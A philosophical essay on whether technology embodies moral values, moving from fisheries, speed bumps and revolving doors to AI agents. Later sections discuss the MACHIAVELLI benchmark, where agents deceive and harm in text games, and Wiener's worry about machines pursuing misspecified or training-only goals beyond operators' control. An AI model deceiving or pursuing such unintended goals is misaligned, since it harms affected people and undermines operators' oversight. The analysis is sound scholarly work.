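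Morrow finds one in overfishing. A large fishery is hard to exhaust with traditional methods but easy with industrial ones. Morrow gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the trap works. Ten people fish the same waters, and each could take an extra haul worth 4 to that person. Every extra haul also depletes the stock, causing a loss of 6 that all ten share equally, so each loses 0.6. With the old gear, an extra haul takes effort equivalent to 5. Then somebody invents a net that cuts the effort to 2.

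| Situation | Value of own haul | Own effort | Own share of the damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old gear, one person takes an extra haul | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| New net, one person takes an extra haul | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
| New net, all ten take one | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| New net, the other nine take one and you do not | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | −5.4 |

With the old gear, nobody takes an extra haul because it would leave them 1.6 worse off. With the new net, each of them gains 1.4 by taking one, whatever the others do. So they all take one, and each ends up 4 worse off than if they had all held back. Anyone who stopped alone would lose 5.4 instead of 4. The fishers are no greedier than they were the year before, and they may fully understand what is happening.

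Morrow thinks many inventions have done something similar. Cars encourage people to move to isolating suburbs, and a family gains little by staying put if everyone else goes. Cheap fossil fuels are changing the climate. He also describes a second kind of case, in which people harm themselves because they care too much about the near future. Television made evenings at home immediately more fun, whereas learning an instrument is tedious for months before it is rewarding. Many people therefore chose television, although learning an instrument would have been better for them in the long run.

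A defender of neutrality can object that the fishers are selfish, which is a vice. Morrow replies that morality does not require people to sacrifice their own interests constantly, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. This is plausible if the other boats have already pushed the catch past what the stock can bear. It is less convincing in the invented fishery, where a fisher who holds back gives up 1.4 but saves the other nine a total of 5.4. She would hold back if she gave their losses even a third of the weight she gives her own, and that does not seem too much to ask. According to the essay on Morrow that IEET published, it is also hard to excuse a fisher who knows that he is adding to the problem.

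Morrow also replies that even if this sort of selfishness deserves condemnation, nearly everyone has some of it and nobody knows how to get rid of it. Saying that technology would do no harm among saints is like saying that there is nothing wrong with a toxic insecticide, and that the trouble is how easily it poisons people. One might object that this seems right as an account of causes, but that a defender of neutrality was talking about blame.

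The same ten fishers did not overfish with the old gear, so their selfishness alone does not explain the damage, even if it makes them partly to blame for it. This shows that it matters which tools people have, but it does not refute Pitt, who can accept every figure in the table and still deny that the net contains a value.

This kind of influence can also do good. The IEET essay points out that technology can make agreements easier to enforce by making it cheaper to monitor people. In the invented fishery, a fine of 1.5 for each extra haul would stop everybody if it were certain to be imposed. A cheap tracking device that made this fine enforceable would undo the harm the net did, again without improving anyone's character.

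### Does it matter that somebody designed it?

Nature also changes people's options, as in Peterson and Spahn's example of the sailor and the storm. Illies and Meijers believe there are important moral differences between artefacts and natural phenomena. Peterson and Spahn object that the idea of an action scheme does not explain what those differences are.

The fishery example supports them. If nobody had invented a net, but a warm current had brought the fish closer to shore and cut the effort of an extra haul from 5 to 2, the figures and the overfishing would have been the same. The influence is the same whether or not anybody designed its source.

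Design affects what we can ask people to answer for. Unlike the current, the net exists because somebody decided to make it, and that person could have made a different one or none at all. Morrow describes an online service that gives voters information about political candidates. If it is hard to use, only well-funded groups will take the trouble, and it will add to their power, whereas an easy version will benefit ordinary voters as well. The designer can often predict this and choose between the two versions, so it is fair to ask her to explain her choice.

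This does not quite match the line between artefacts and nature. Heyndels mentions paths that travellers wear into the ground without meaning to make anything. People make these paths, but nobody chooses their routes. The revolving door is a mixed case because somebody designed it, but not to keep out wheelchairs. Once the building's owner knows that it keeps them out, however, leaving it as it is becomes her decision. The same would be true if a boulder rolled down a hill and blocked the entrance, and she left it there. The difference seems to depend on whether someone could have foreseen and prevented the effect, which is often possible with designed things but not with storms.

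Peterson and Spahn can accept all this, since it is a difference in what designers and owners must answer for, and they have never denied that people are responsible for what they make. It also doesn't follow that inventors should be penalized for every bad effect of their inventions. Morrow warns that such effects are very hard to predict, and that few reasonable engineers would develop anything new if society might later punish them for how others used it.

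Anyone who argues that technology is not morally neutral, and wants to find a difference between a net and a current in the objects themselves, has to look beyond their effects. A net has a purpose, catching fish, which a current lacks even when it brings the fish just as close.

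## Can an artefact embody a moral value?

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes build their account of embodied value on the purposes for which people make things. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, quotes the two conditions they lay down. In plain words, an artefact embodies a value if:

- its designers made it for that value, and
- the properties they gave it can help to achieve the value in the right circumstances.

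The conditions must also be connected, meaning that the artefact serves the value because its designers made it to. A sea dike meets these conditions, so it embodies safety. A bread knife may help keep people healthy, but it does not embody health, because nobody designs bread knives for that.

If a builder means a dike to protect a town but makes it of loose sand, the dike does not embody the safety he intended. A sound dike that gives way in a freak storm may still have embodied safety. Miller adds that these values depend on people and their circumstances, so a gun drifting through outer space carries no value, and any value it carries for us would not hold for aliens it could not harm.

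Klenk objects that this account lets designers settle an artefact's value permanently. Later users can destroy the value by wrecking the artefact, but they can't give the artefact a different one. Suppose a conqueror built a castle to subdue a town, and the town has used it as a children's hospital for two hundred years. It seems odd to say that the castle still embodies oppression and has never embodied anything better. Klenk also argues that designers' intentions are hard to discover, and that two people might make physically identical objects for different reasons. Tollon adds that if we have to consult the designers' intentions to find the value, then the value seems to be in their heads, and there is little point in saying that the object embodies it.

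The objection about identical objects is weaker than it looks, because a thing's history can make a difference to what it is even when nobody could discover that history by examining it. A forged banknote that matches a real one in every fibre is still a forgery because of who printed it. The castle is a more serious problem, since the account includes only the beginning of the castle's history and leaves out its two hundred years as a hospital.

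### What a thing makes likely

Klenk replaces the designer's intention with affordances, the actions that an artefact makes possible or easy for a particular kind of user. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to a dog. Tollon reports that, on Klenk's account, artefacts can embody values if they enable valuable actions. A dike lets people farm and sleep behind it, whatever its builders intended, and a castle can gain a new value when people start to use it differently.

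Klenk compares affordances with colours to answer the worry that this view makes an artefact's value depend on what each user happens to want, which is close to what defenders of neutrality believe. Perhaps a tomato is red because it would look red to normal people in normal light, but it is still red in a dark cupboard. In the same way, a glass of water affords drinking even if nobody in the room is thirsty.

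Tollon thinks affordances also vary in strength. An AK-47 and a small handgun can both kill, but the rifle invites killing far more strongly. Even the design of a form can strongly invite a particular choice. When British pension schemes began to enrol workers unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, according to research Tollon cites.

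It is less clear why an affordance should count as a moral value. Klenk answers that some of the dispositions artefacts encourage, such as curiosity, are valuable in themselves, and that whatever helps to enable them can be valuable in itself too. But oxygen helps to enable every act of kindness, and nobody thinks it embodies kindness. The account also fails to distinguish artefacts from natural objects. A natural harbour shelters boats as well as a sea wall does, so if enabling safe mooring is enough to embody safety, the harbour embodies it too. Klenk could accept this, since he only needs to show that artefacts are not neutral, but then his claim would no longer be about technology in particular.

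### What its features are for

Miller looks for values in an artefact's material features. He holds that we may say an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. He supports this with the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, which made them faster, and they did not keep different people's ashes apart. This design could not be justified by a wish to let families bury their dead.

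This makes values easier to discover than if one had to find out what the designers were thinking. But Miller's principle applies only when there is "no other reasonable justification". A council that puts high bars on its benches to keep homeless people from lying down can say that the bars help elderly people stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the principle does not apply to the benches, even if the council never considered elderly people.

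Miller thinks it matters a good deal whether things like the furnaces embody values. He imagines a world where most people have turned into flesh-eating zombies and the survivors are considering death camps for them. He argues that if such camps embody evil, nobody should build them even then, whereas if they are neutral, engineers have to weigh their good uses against their bad ones. But Pitt's thesis does not imply that an artefact's good and bad uses are close to balanced. Someone who thinks that gas chambers contain no values can still refuse to build them because of what people will almost certainly do with them.

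Heyndels bases his answer on functions, including ones nobody intended. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, though no member of the tribe made it for that purpose or has noticed the effect. He describes two ways in which functions can give an artefact a value. In the simpler one, the artefact's original purpose was morally good, and so are most of its later uses, or both are bad. If most of the later uses are instead the moral opposite of the original purpose, the artefact can come to embody a different value, so this account gives a sensible answer about the castle.

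An artefact can also go against a value by causing harm that nobody intended. Heyndels and Miller both mention an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels says that such products go against fairness by contributing to social inequality, even if their makers meant well. But he admits that this sort of function is extremely inclusive, since even the water bottle on a person's desk contributes something to the global economy. The bottle presumably also contributes, very slightly, to whatever is unfair about that economy, so Heyndels needs some way to distinguish it from the camera. The obvious one is that the camera itself works better for some people than for others.

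### Charges that pull in opposite directions

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and digital ethics, thinks that artefacts are never neutral. In OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), he argues that people confuse a ball that is at rest because no forces act on it with one that is at rest because equal forces push it in opposite directions. In the same way, technology can look neutral when it is actually "double-charged", with values that pull towards both good and evil.

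An artefact's pulls towards good and evil need not be equal. Floridi thinks a coffee maker leans heavily towards good, although people can burn their fingers on it. A bayonet leans towards evil, and an ordinary knife is closer to balance. Designers can change the balance. A child's small, blunt butter knife is not much use for stabbing, and a gun that fires only for its verified owner is harder for anyone else to misuse.

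This view has the advantage of allowing for degrees, since a bayonet and a butter knife seem to differ morally without either being wholly good or wholly bad. But Floridi thinks every artefact has a charge because somebody designed it, within a culture and for some uses rather than others. His examples include chopsticks and forks, which fit that description, but preferring one to the other is usually a matter of table manners, so he still has to show that the values involved are moral.

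Floridi's picture also requires us to compare a technology's pull towards good with its pull towards bad. Heyndels's doubt about whether values can cancel each other out applies here too, because nobody has said how much safety would offset a given amount of unfairness. Floridi thinks the pull towards good is much stronger in digital technologies, including AI, and he calls them a force for good "when properly designed". That qualification makes the claim hard to dispute, but the claim then tells us little about the systems people have built.

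### Three speed bumps

The accounts are easier to compare if we apply them all to the same three cases. Suppose a council lays a speed bump outside a school, and drivers slow down. In another street, a garage owner secretly lays an identical bump, hoping it will break people's suspensions and bring him customers. Drivers slow down there too, and the street becomes safer. In a third street, the council lays a bump for safety, but drivers swerve on to the pavement to avoid it.

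| What the account looks at | Council's bump, drivers slow down | Garage owner's bump, drivers slow down | Council's bump, drivers swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' intentions | Embodies safety | Does not embody safety | Does not embody safety |
| Affordances | Embodies safety | Embodies safety | Does not embody safety |
| Material features | Embodies safety | Unclear | Does not embody safety |
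| Functions | Embodies safety | Embodies safety once people keep it for that purpose | Goes against safety |
| Charges | Leans towards good | Good effects, bad design | Bad effects, good design |

The council's successful speed bump embodies a moral value on all five accounts. This agreement may be why speed bumps and dikes are such popular examples, but it also makes them no help in choosing between the accounts. The garage owner's bump is more useful. We can think badly of him for his intentions, but they are a poor reason to dig up the bump. If the residents ask the council to leave it in place, they are judging it by what it does, as Klenk would.

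Pitt could describe all three bumps without using the word "embody", by saying that a bump causes people to drive slowly and that people value slow driving outside schools. This is true, but it leaves out a difference between a bump and a knife. The shape of the council's bump, together with how people drive, gives us good reason to expect safer streets, but we can't tell from a knife's shape alone whether its next use will be good or bad. The bump therefore meets the test for non-neutrality that Swoboda and Lauwaert propose. Its difference from the knife is real, though whether we say that the bump embodies a value is partly a choice of words.

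### The revolving door

Revolving doors with narrow compartments keep out people in wheelchairs, even if nobody wanted them to. Anyone can predict this before the door is used by measuring a compartment and a wheelchair.

The door does not embody unfairness on van de Poel and Kroes's account, because nobody designed it to exclude anyone. Klenk would look at what the door allows different people to do. It lets most people into the building and blocks others, so it seems to embody something good for the first group and something bad for the second. Floridi's view would lead us to expect this mixed result.

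Miller's principle does not show that the revolving door embodies a bad value, since keeping out the wind is a reasonable justification for its shape. But he offers the principle only as a sufficient condition, so the door might still embody one. He also thinks that unintended effects can reveal what makers took for granted. When colour film was new, laboratories calibrated their prints against a photograph of a white woman, and darker skin often came out wrong. A narrow revolving door may also reveal that its makers never thought of wheelchair users as customers. But overlooking wheelchair users does not show that the makers valued excluding them.

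Heyndels seems to have the best answer, that the revolving door goes against fairness whatever its makers thought. If the owner then puts an ordinary automatic door beside it, nobody is shut out any longer, though the revolving door has not changed. The unfairness therefore belonged to the entrance as a whole, not to the revolving door alone. Miller describes a much larger case of the same kind in the New York subway, which has many staircases and few lifts. The original builders could have made it accessible, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water pipes and power lines. Since a staircase is harmless when there is a lift beside it, the subway is unfair because so many of its staircases have none.

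The argument that the door never embodied a value would apply equally to a dike, which protects nobody if the sea retreats. Embodied values, if there are any, depend on a thing's surroundings as well as its shape. This is no objection to them, since whether something is poisonous also depends on who eats it.

### From dikes to programs that choose

Van de Poel extended his account to AI in 2020. He treats an AI system as a combination of artefacts, people, institutions, artificial agents and the technical rules that govern those agents. Artificial agents are programs that act and adapt by themselves. They can embody a value in much the way a dike can, if their designers intended the value and the agents promote it when used properly. Unlike a dike, an artificial agent may contain a representation of the value. It may also change as it learns and lose a value its designers gave it, so people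 have to keep checking and redesigning the system after it is in operation. Van de Poel does not think this makes an artificial agent a moral agent.

Swoboda and Lauwaert agree that AI systems can carry moral values, but they give a reason that van de Poel does not use, which is that these systems choose between options. They argue that an artificial agent even fits Pitt's own definition of having a value:

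1. To have a value is to prefer some state of affairs and to be moved to bring it about.
2. An artificial agent's goal represents a state that it prefers, and its decisions work towards that state. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the goal of winning and chooses its moves accordingly.
3. A moral value is also a preference for some state of affairs.
4. So an agent whose decisions work towards a morally preferable state has a moral value embedded in it.

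The first premise leaves out the endorsement that his definition requires, so Pitt could still deny that AlphaGo endorses winning. But he would have to explain what endorsing involves beyond ranking the options and acting on that ranking.

Swoboda and Lauwaert also require an artefact to have an internal representation of morality before it can embody a moral value. They deny that a cash machine embodies honesty when it shows people their correct balance, because it only follows instructions and has no representation of honesty. This does not fit well with their own test. The design of a cash machine gives excellent reason to expect honest statements, just as the design of a dike gives reason to expect dry land. If that is enough to embody a value, the cash machine embodies honesty. It would be simpler to say that it does, and that a system with a model of morality embodies its values in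 a further way.

They add that if Pitt were right, it would be conceptually impossible to build moral values into AI, and research on doing so would be futile. This doesn't follow either. Engineers could build a machine that reliably does what an honest person would do, and Pitt could welcome it while insisting that the honesty belonged to the engineers.

### An artificial conscience

Swoboda and Lauwaert support their argument with results from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads about a situation and picks what to do next. Pan and colleagues labelled the scenes and choices for killing, stealing, deception and ten other kinds of wrongdoing to count an agent's offences.

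In one scene a masked hunter, Sir Percy Renfrew, is pointing a rifle at the player when a friend distracts him. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or sweep his legs from under him. The game rewards eliminating Renfrew as an achievement. An agent trained only to collect achievements therefore has an incentive to shoot him, and its training includes no penalty for doing so.

The "artificial conscience" is a second program, a language model trained on everyday situations that people had labelled according to their moral intuitions. It scores each available action for immorality, and a higher score lowers the reward the agent expects from that action. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 5 from shooting Renfrew and 3 from kicking his legs away. If the conscience takes 4 off the first and 1 off the second, shooting is worth 1 and kicking 2, so the agent becomes more likely to kick.

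With the conscience, the agent behaved better in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience did badly on deception because the benchmark counts white lies and lies of omission, which the conscience's training examples did not clearly label as wrong. They also suggest that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice, but they could not access the data needed to check this.

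The other comparison used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. One version was also told to play as a good and moral person, which included not lying, stealing or harming others. It did better than the ordinary version in every category except deception, where it was marginally worse. A version that was additionally told not to care about achievements behaved best overall. Players can earn some achievements only by doing wrong, such as being very mean to a child.

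Developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times, so these results are no guide to how present models behave. They do show that a moral score or instruction can change what an agent does across many stories. But Swoboda and Lauwaert go further and say that the agents' decisions were consistently in line with moral values. Doing less harm than an agent that ignores morality is a low standard, which an agent could meet while still doing a great deal of harm. The evidence is particularly weak for honesty, the value in Swoboda and Lauwaert's example of the bookshop customer. Neither the conscience nor the instruction reduced deception, although the instruction explicitly forbade lying.

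The instruction is also a doubtful example of a value built into the design, because the operator types it in and another operator can leave it out or type the opposite. A defender of neutrality could compare it to the word painted on a danger sign. The conscience is a better example because it is part of how the agent chooses.

### Having a value or imitating one

Even the conscience might only imitate a value, but where its scores came from can't settle whether it does. They come from examples that people labelled, so it might only predict what those people would condemn, without condemning anything itself. But children also learn what is wrong from what adults tell them, and many grow up to value honesty.

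A better reason for doubt is that the same conscience would work equally well in a villain. Suppose a programmer changes one line so that the agent adds the immorality score to its expected reward instead of subtracting it. Shooting Renfrew is now worth 9 and kicking him is worth 4. The program still represents right and wrong exactly as before, but now uses that representation to find the worst thing it can do. So representing morality is not the same as valuing it. If the original agent has a value, that must be because of what it does with the scores.

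Admittedly, a brain surgeon with enough skill could turn an honest woman into a liar, and this would not show that she had never valued honesty. But before the operation she could have said what was wrong with lying, and she might have refused it. She could also have decided that her parents were too strict about white lies. The agent in the games only has a number for each action, and nothing in the method as Swoboda and Lauwaert describe it lets the agent assess whether that number is right.

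This contrast is less sharp for a language model, which can produce reasons against lying on request. But Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to treat their output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding. People do this even when they do not believe that the system understands anything. A moving speech against lying is therefore weak evidence that the model values honesty, particularly if it goes on to deceive people in the game. Better evidence would be that the model tells the truth in new situations where lying would give it an advantage.

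Swoboda and Lauwaert treat a value as whatever ranks options and guides choices. They do not claim that their agents are conscious or have beliefs and desires as people do. On their definition, an agent really has a value if its ranking of options guides its choices. Miller's definition leads to much the same result, but Pitt's leaves open whether the agent has the value, because he requires endorsement.

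The agent with the conscience can therefore embody a concern for avoiding harm, in roughly the sense in which a dike embodies safety, if its design gives good reason to expect less harm. Neither this nor the game results show that the agent cares about harm. But we can predict an agent's behaviour from how it ranks outcomes, whether or not it cares about them. For example, we can expect a chess program to take an undefended queen even if it doesn't care about winning.

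## In what sense can a machine have a goal its operator did not intend?

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued about this question in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel was an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener took such programs as evidence that machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel replied that machines produce only what people have put into them. Both were largely right, because they were defending different claims.

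### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular opinion that a machine must always remain subject to its makers.

Wiener's main evidence was machines that learned to play checkers. The simplest checkers machine gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces it has and how freely they can move. It uses these weights to score each legal move, then makes the one with the highest score. A learning machine also periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, although it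 was still clumsy in the endgame.

He concluded that these machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. That is an odd description of Samuel's program. Samuel wanted it to play well, and it was still working towards the goal he had given it when it beat people.

But Wiener's argument depended mainly on how long it takes people to understand a machine. He accepted that people may be able to work out, sooner or later, why any machine behaves as it does, but he worried that this could take much longer than the machine takes to act. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

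Slow understanding is most dangerous when the machine is working towards the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener advised checking, before starting such a machine, that the purpose we give it is one "which we really desire".

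### Samuel's reply

*Science* published Samuel's answer that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, except when it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from these by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

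Ada Lovelace had expressed a similar view in the 1840s, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". A 1977 article in Creative Computing accepted that her remark is literally true, since a computer always needs a program.

Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming computers for human failings. He preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had said that machines were dangerous because they embodied our own stupidities and shortcomings, not because they had a will of their own.

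Wiener could have said the same in 1960. A factory owner who wants a profit but asks for as many bottles as possible has built his own mistake into the factory. Like Samuel, Wiener did not blame the machine. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness".

### Origin and match

Samuel's reply runs together two claims:

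- A machine's goal has a human origin, because it comes from what people put into the machine.
- A machine's goal matches a human intention, because it is what those people wanted.

The first claim does not imply the second. If I write the wrong house number on an envelope, the address comes entirely from me, but the letter goes to a house I did not intend. Samuel blurs the difference between intending and specifying when he writes of intentions "as specified in advance". The factory owner intended to make a profit but specified maximum output, and the factory works towards what he specified.

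Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc* takes a much older example from theology. In the orthodox Jewish and Christian view, God created the Devil, so all the Devil's power to act would seem to come from God. Yet the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* are about a contest between them. Readers of these books easily understand how a creature could owe everything to its creator and still work against him.

Subsidiary intentions also do not always belong to the person who had the original intention. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to cut the cost of heating the office, and the clerk decides to brick up the windows. The clerk derived this plan from the manager's instruction, but the manager never intended it and would have forbidden it if she had thought of it. A programmer is often in the manager's position. Another passage in Creative Computing says that writing general rules for how a program should adapt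 does not enable the programmer to grasp what will follow after millions of operations.

So we can believe that machines work towards unintended goals without believing in magic. Samuel could still say that such a goal is not the machine's own because it came from outside, but people's goals also have sources outside them. *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which something else imposes on a system, from derivative goals, which the system produces from them. On this scheme, the innate drives of humans and animals are original goals. My hunger is still my own, although I did not choose it. Any reason to deny that machines have goals must therefore be that they are the wrong kind of thing to have them, not that people supplied the goals.

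### What is a goal without a mind?

Wiener had already proposed an answer in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour purposeful if it is directed at some final state, and thought this requires feedback, in which signals from the target correct the behaviour along the way. A person can fire a gun for a purpose, but the gun works equally well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it changes course when its target does. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), cyberneticians concluded from this that there is no essential difference between such a torpedo's movements and a person's intentional ones.

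That lesson is too strong, since a torpedo cannot consider whether it ought to sink the ship. The definition also has trouble with cases where the target is absent. If the ship has already left, the torpedo receives no signals, but it still seems right to say that it is searching for a ship.

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, a system can have a goal even if the target is not present. We take the intentional stance towards a system when we predict what it will do by treating it as having goals and beliefs. Dung uses this idea in *Understanding Artificial Agency* to define a minimal sense of a goal, on which a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. It is useful to say that a chess program is trying to capture the queen, but not that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that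 the calculator keeps seeking or maintaining. Dung adds that the goal is not merely the observer's interpretation, because the pattern in the behaviour is real.

A sceptic might answer that we can also predict a river by saying that it wants to reach the sea. It even finds its way round rocks. The causal test that Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Agents* (2022) helps here. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change the way it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A river fails this test. If a short climb would bring the water to the sea much sooner, it would still flow downhill. ("Agent" in this sense does not mean moral agent.)

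Dung thinks that no single test is enough, so he describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness runs from the minimal sense above to a more demanding one, in which the system represents how good various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them. A commuter who drives to her old office out of habit, after the firm has moved, lacks this sort of control that morning.
- Autonomy is the ability to act without someone else starting the action, and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
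- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another person's help.
- Planning is the ability to take steps now for the sake of later ones. Dung counts it only if the system has learned which steps are useful.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which may require being able to reflect on those reasons and reject them.

### Three machines compared

A thermostat has a goal on the feedback definition, because it switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. But calling this a goal adds little to a description of the switch, and the thermostat fails the causal test. If an electrician wires it to the air conditioning by mistake, it will respond to the cold by cooling the room further. Somebody would soon fix the wiring, but then that person would be adapting, and Samuel would be right to say that the goal was that person's all along.

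Chess programs are harder to dismiss. Suppose we change the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A finished program that no longer learns might go on playing as before. But if we let a program that learns by playing against itself learn again under the new rules, it would learn to get checkmated without anyone telling it which moves to change. So the result of the test depends on whether we count the learning process as part of the system.

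A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs or send messages, read the results and decide what to do next. Suppose someone asks it to copy some files, but the usual command now moves them instead. A capable agent may notice that the originals are gone, put them back and try another command. It has then adapted to a change in what its actions do, within a single task and without further training.

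Dung, writing about a version of ChatGPT without such tools, says it acts only when somebody prompts it and can affect the world only through what people do with its text. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026) describe newer systems that act on the world and form their own plans and sub-goals. They add that, for now, people mostly still set the final goals. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there.

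| Test | Thermostat | Chess program that learns | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback correct its behaviour? | Yes | Yes, through the opponent's moves | Yes, if it checks its results |
| Does it help to predict it by its goal? | Barely | Yes | Often |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No | Yes, if it can learn again | Often, within one task |
| Where is it strongest on Dung's dimensions? | Efficacy, since it heats real rooms | Planning | Planning, and efficacy through its tools |

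The last row shows why Dung does not put agency on a single scale. A thermostat affects the physical world directly but does not plan, while a chess program plans but may affect only a board on a screen. Neither acts for reasons in Dung's demanding sense, and it is doubtful whether a language-model agent does. Acting for reasons may matter a great deal for moral agency, but it matters much less for goal divergence, since a system can work towards the wrong outcome without doing so.

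### Objectives that people state badly

A machine's goal can differ from its operator's intention in at least four ways. The most familiar is that someone states the objective badly, giving the machine a proxy for what they want. The owner of Wiener's factory wanted money and had no use for bottles he could not sell, but he told the machine to maximise the number of bottles because making more of them usually brought in more money. The remedy for this kind of error is to replace the objective.

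An objective can also be correct but leave out something else that matters. Wiener mentions W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son. The man did want £200, but he also wanted his son to live and did not think to say so. He needed to add that condition to his wish rather than wish for something other than the money.

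### A delivery system that leaves out the street

A small calculation shows how much value can be lost through an omission. Suppose a company's automated vehicles deliver parcels along a residential street, and a computer sets their speed, *v*, anywhere from 0 to 10. Faster vehicles make more deliveries, which are worth 2*v*, but they also bring noise and danger to the street, a harm of 0.2*v*². The net value is therefore 2*v* − 0.2*v*².

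Increasing the vehicles' speed, *v*, adds to the value of the deliveries at a constant rate of 2. It adds to the harm at a rate of 0.4*v*, which grows with speed. The two rates are equal when *v* is 5, so that is the best speed.

| Speed | Value of deliveries | Harm to the street | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

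If the company's only instruction is to maximise deliveries, the system will choose a speed of 10. The harm then equals the value of the deliveries, so the street and the company together are no better off than if there were no vehicles. A manager who looks only at the deliveries will not notice anything wrong, because the deliveries are worth twice as much as at the best speed.

Including a rough estimate of the harm may not improve the outcome. Suppose the company counts the harm at half its true size. The system then maximises 2*v* − 0.1*v*², which is highest at a speed of exactly 10, so its choice does not change. If the company instead counts the harm at twice its true size, the system chooses a speed of 2.5 and the net value is 3.75. In this example it is much better to exaggerate the harm than to understate it by the same factor.

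The omission also does more harm as the vehicles get faster. If their top speed were 5, a system that ignored the street would choose 5, which happens to be ideal, and nobody would discover the mistake. With a top speed of 12, it would choose 12, and the net value would be −4.8. An instruction can therefore be harmless for years and become harmful after an upgrade.

The system's goal differs from the company's, although both involve deliveries. The company did not want as many deliveries as possible regardless of what else was lost. What a person is willing to give up for something is part of what they intend, and the system would give up everything that its instructions leave out. The harm to the street is still a side effect, like a revolving door's effect on people in wheelchairs, since the system would choose 10 even if nobody lived there.

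It also matters that the system adjusts. If the residents install speed bumps and the computer chooses routes as well as speeds, it may send the vehicles down the next street instead. A revolving door does not find another way to keep people out when somebody opens a side entrance.

### Goals that fit only the training

A machine can also acquire an unintended goal when its objective is correct and complete. Suppose the company trains a delivery robot by giving it a reward only when a parcel reaches the address on the label. On every street where it trains, the customer's house happens to be the one with a blue gate. The robot could learn to go to the address on the label or to the blue gate. Either would earn the full reward, so the company cannot tell from the robot's score which it has learned. If it has learned to go to the blue gate, then in a new town it could carry parcels past the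 right houses to other houses with blue gates.

Wiener's warning does not quite cover this case. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener says that a system learns if it adjusts its method to do better by some criterion of merit. He feared that people would choose the wrong criterion. Here they chose the right one, but two different goals did equally well by it in the streets where the robot trained.

Samuel's formula fits this case even less well. The robot's interest in blue gates has a human origin in the sense that people chose the training streets and the learning method. But no programmer specified it in advance, and it serves nothing a programmer wanted. Calling it a subsidiary intention of the programmer would leave the word "intention" with almost no meaning.

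Chai and Railton think the old saying that machines yield only what people build into them is increasingly out of date. They mention AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it improved as they took human input away. This is good evidence that a machine can find methods nobody gave it, but not that it can acquire a new final goal, because AlphaZero's developers wanted it to win and it did. The blue gates would be a better example if real systems ever learn such goals, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

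### Designers and operators who want different things

Even a machine that does exactly what its designer intended can work against its operator. Suppose a hotel chain secretly pays the maker of a navigation program to lead drivers past its hotels. The program searches for routes that pass the hotels without adding enough time for drivers to notice. A driver who sets it to find the quickest way home is operating a system with a goal she did not choose and would reject.

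Samuel's formula fits this case exactly, since the program's apparent intentions are the programmer's, as specified in advance. But the driver is not the programmer, so the formula doesn't help her. Samuel's reply seems to rule out goal divergence only if we forget that a machine's designer and its operator may want different things.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The father hoped that a chess program would teach his daughter to enjoy the game, but its designers had built it to win, and it achieved their goal without achieving his.

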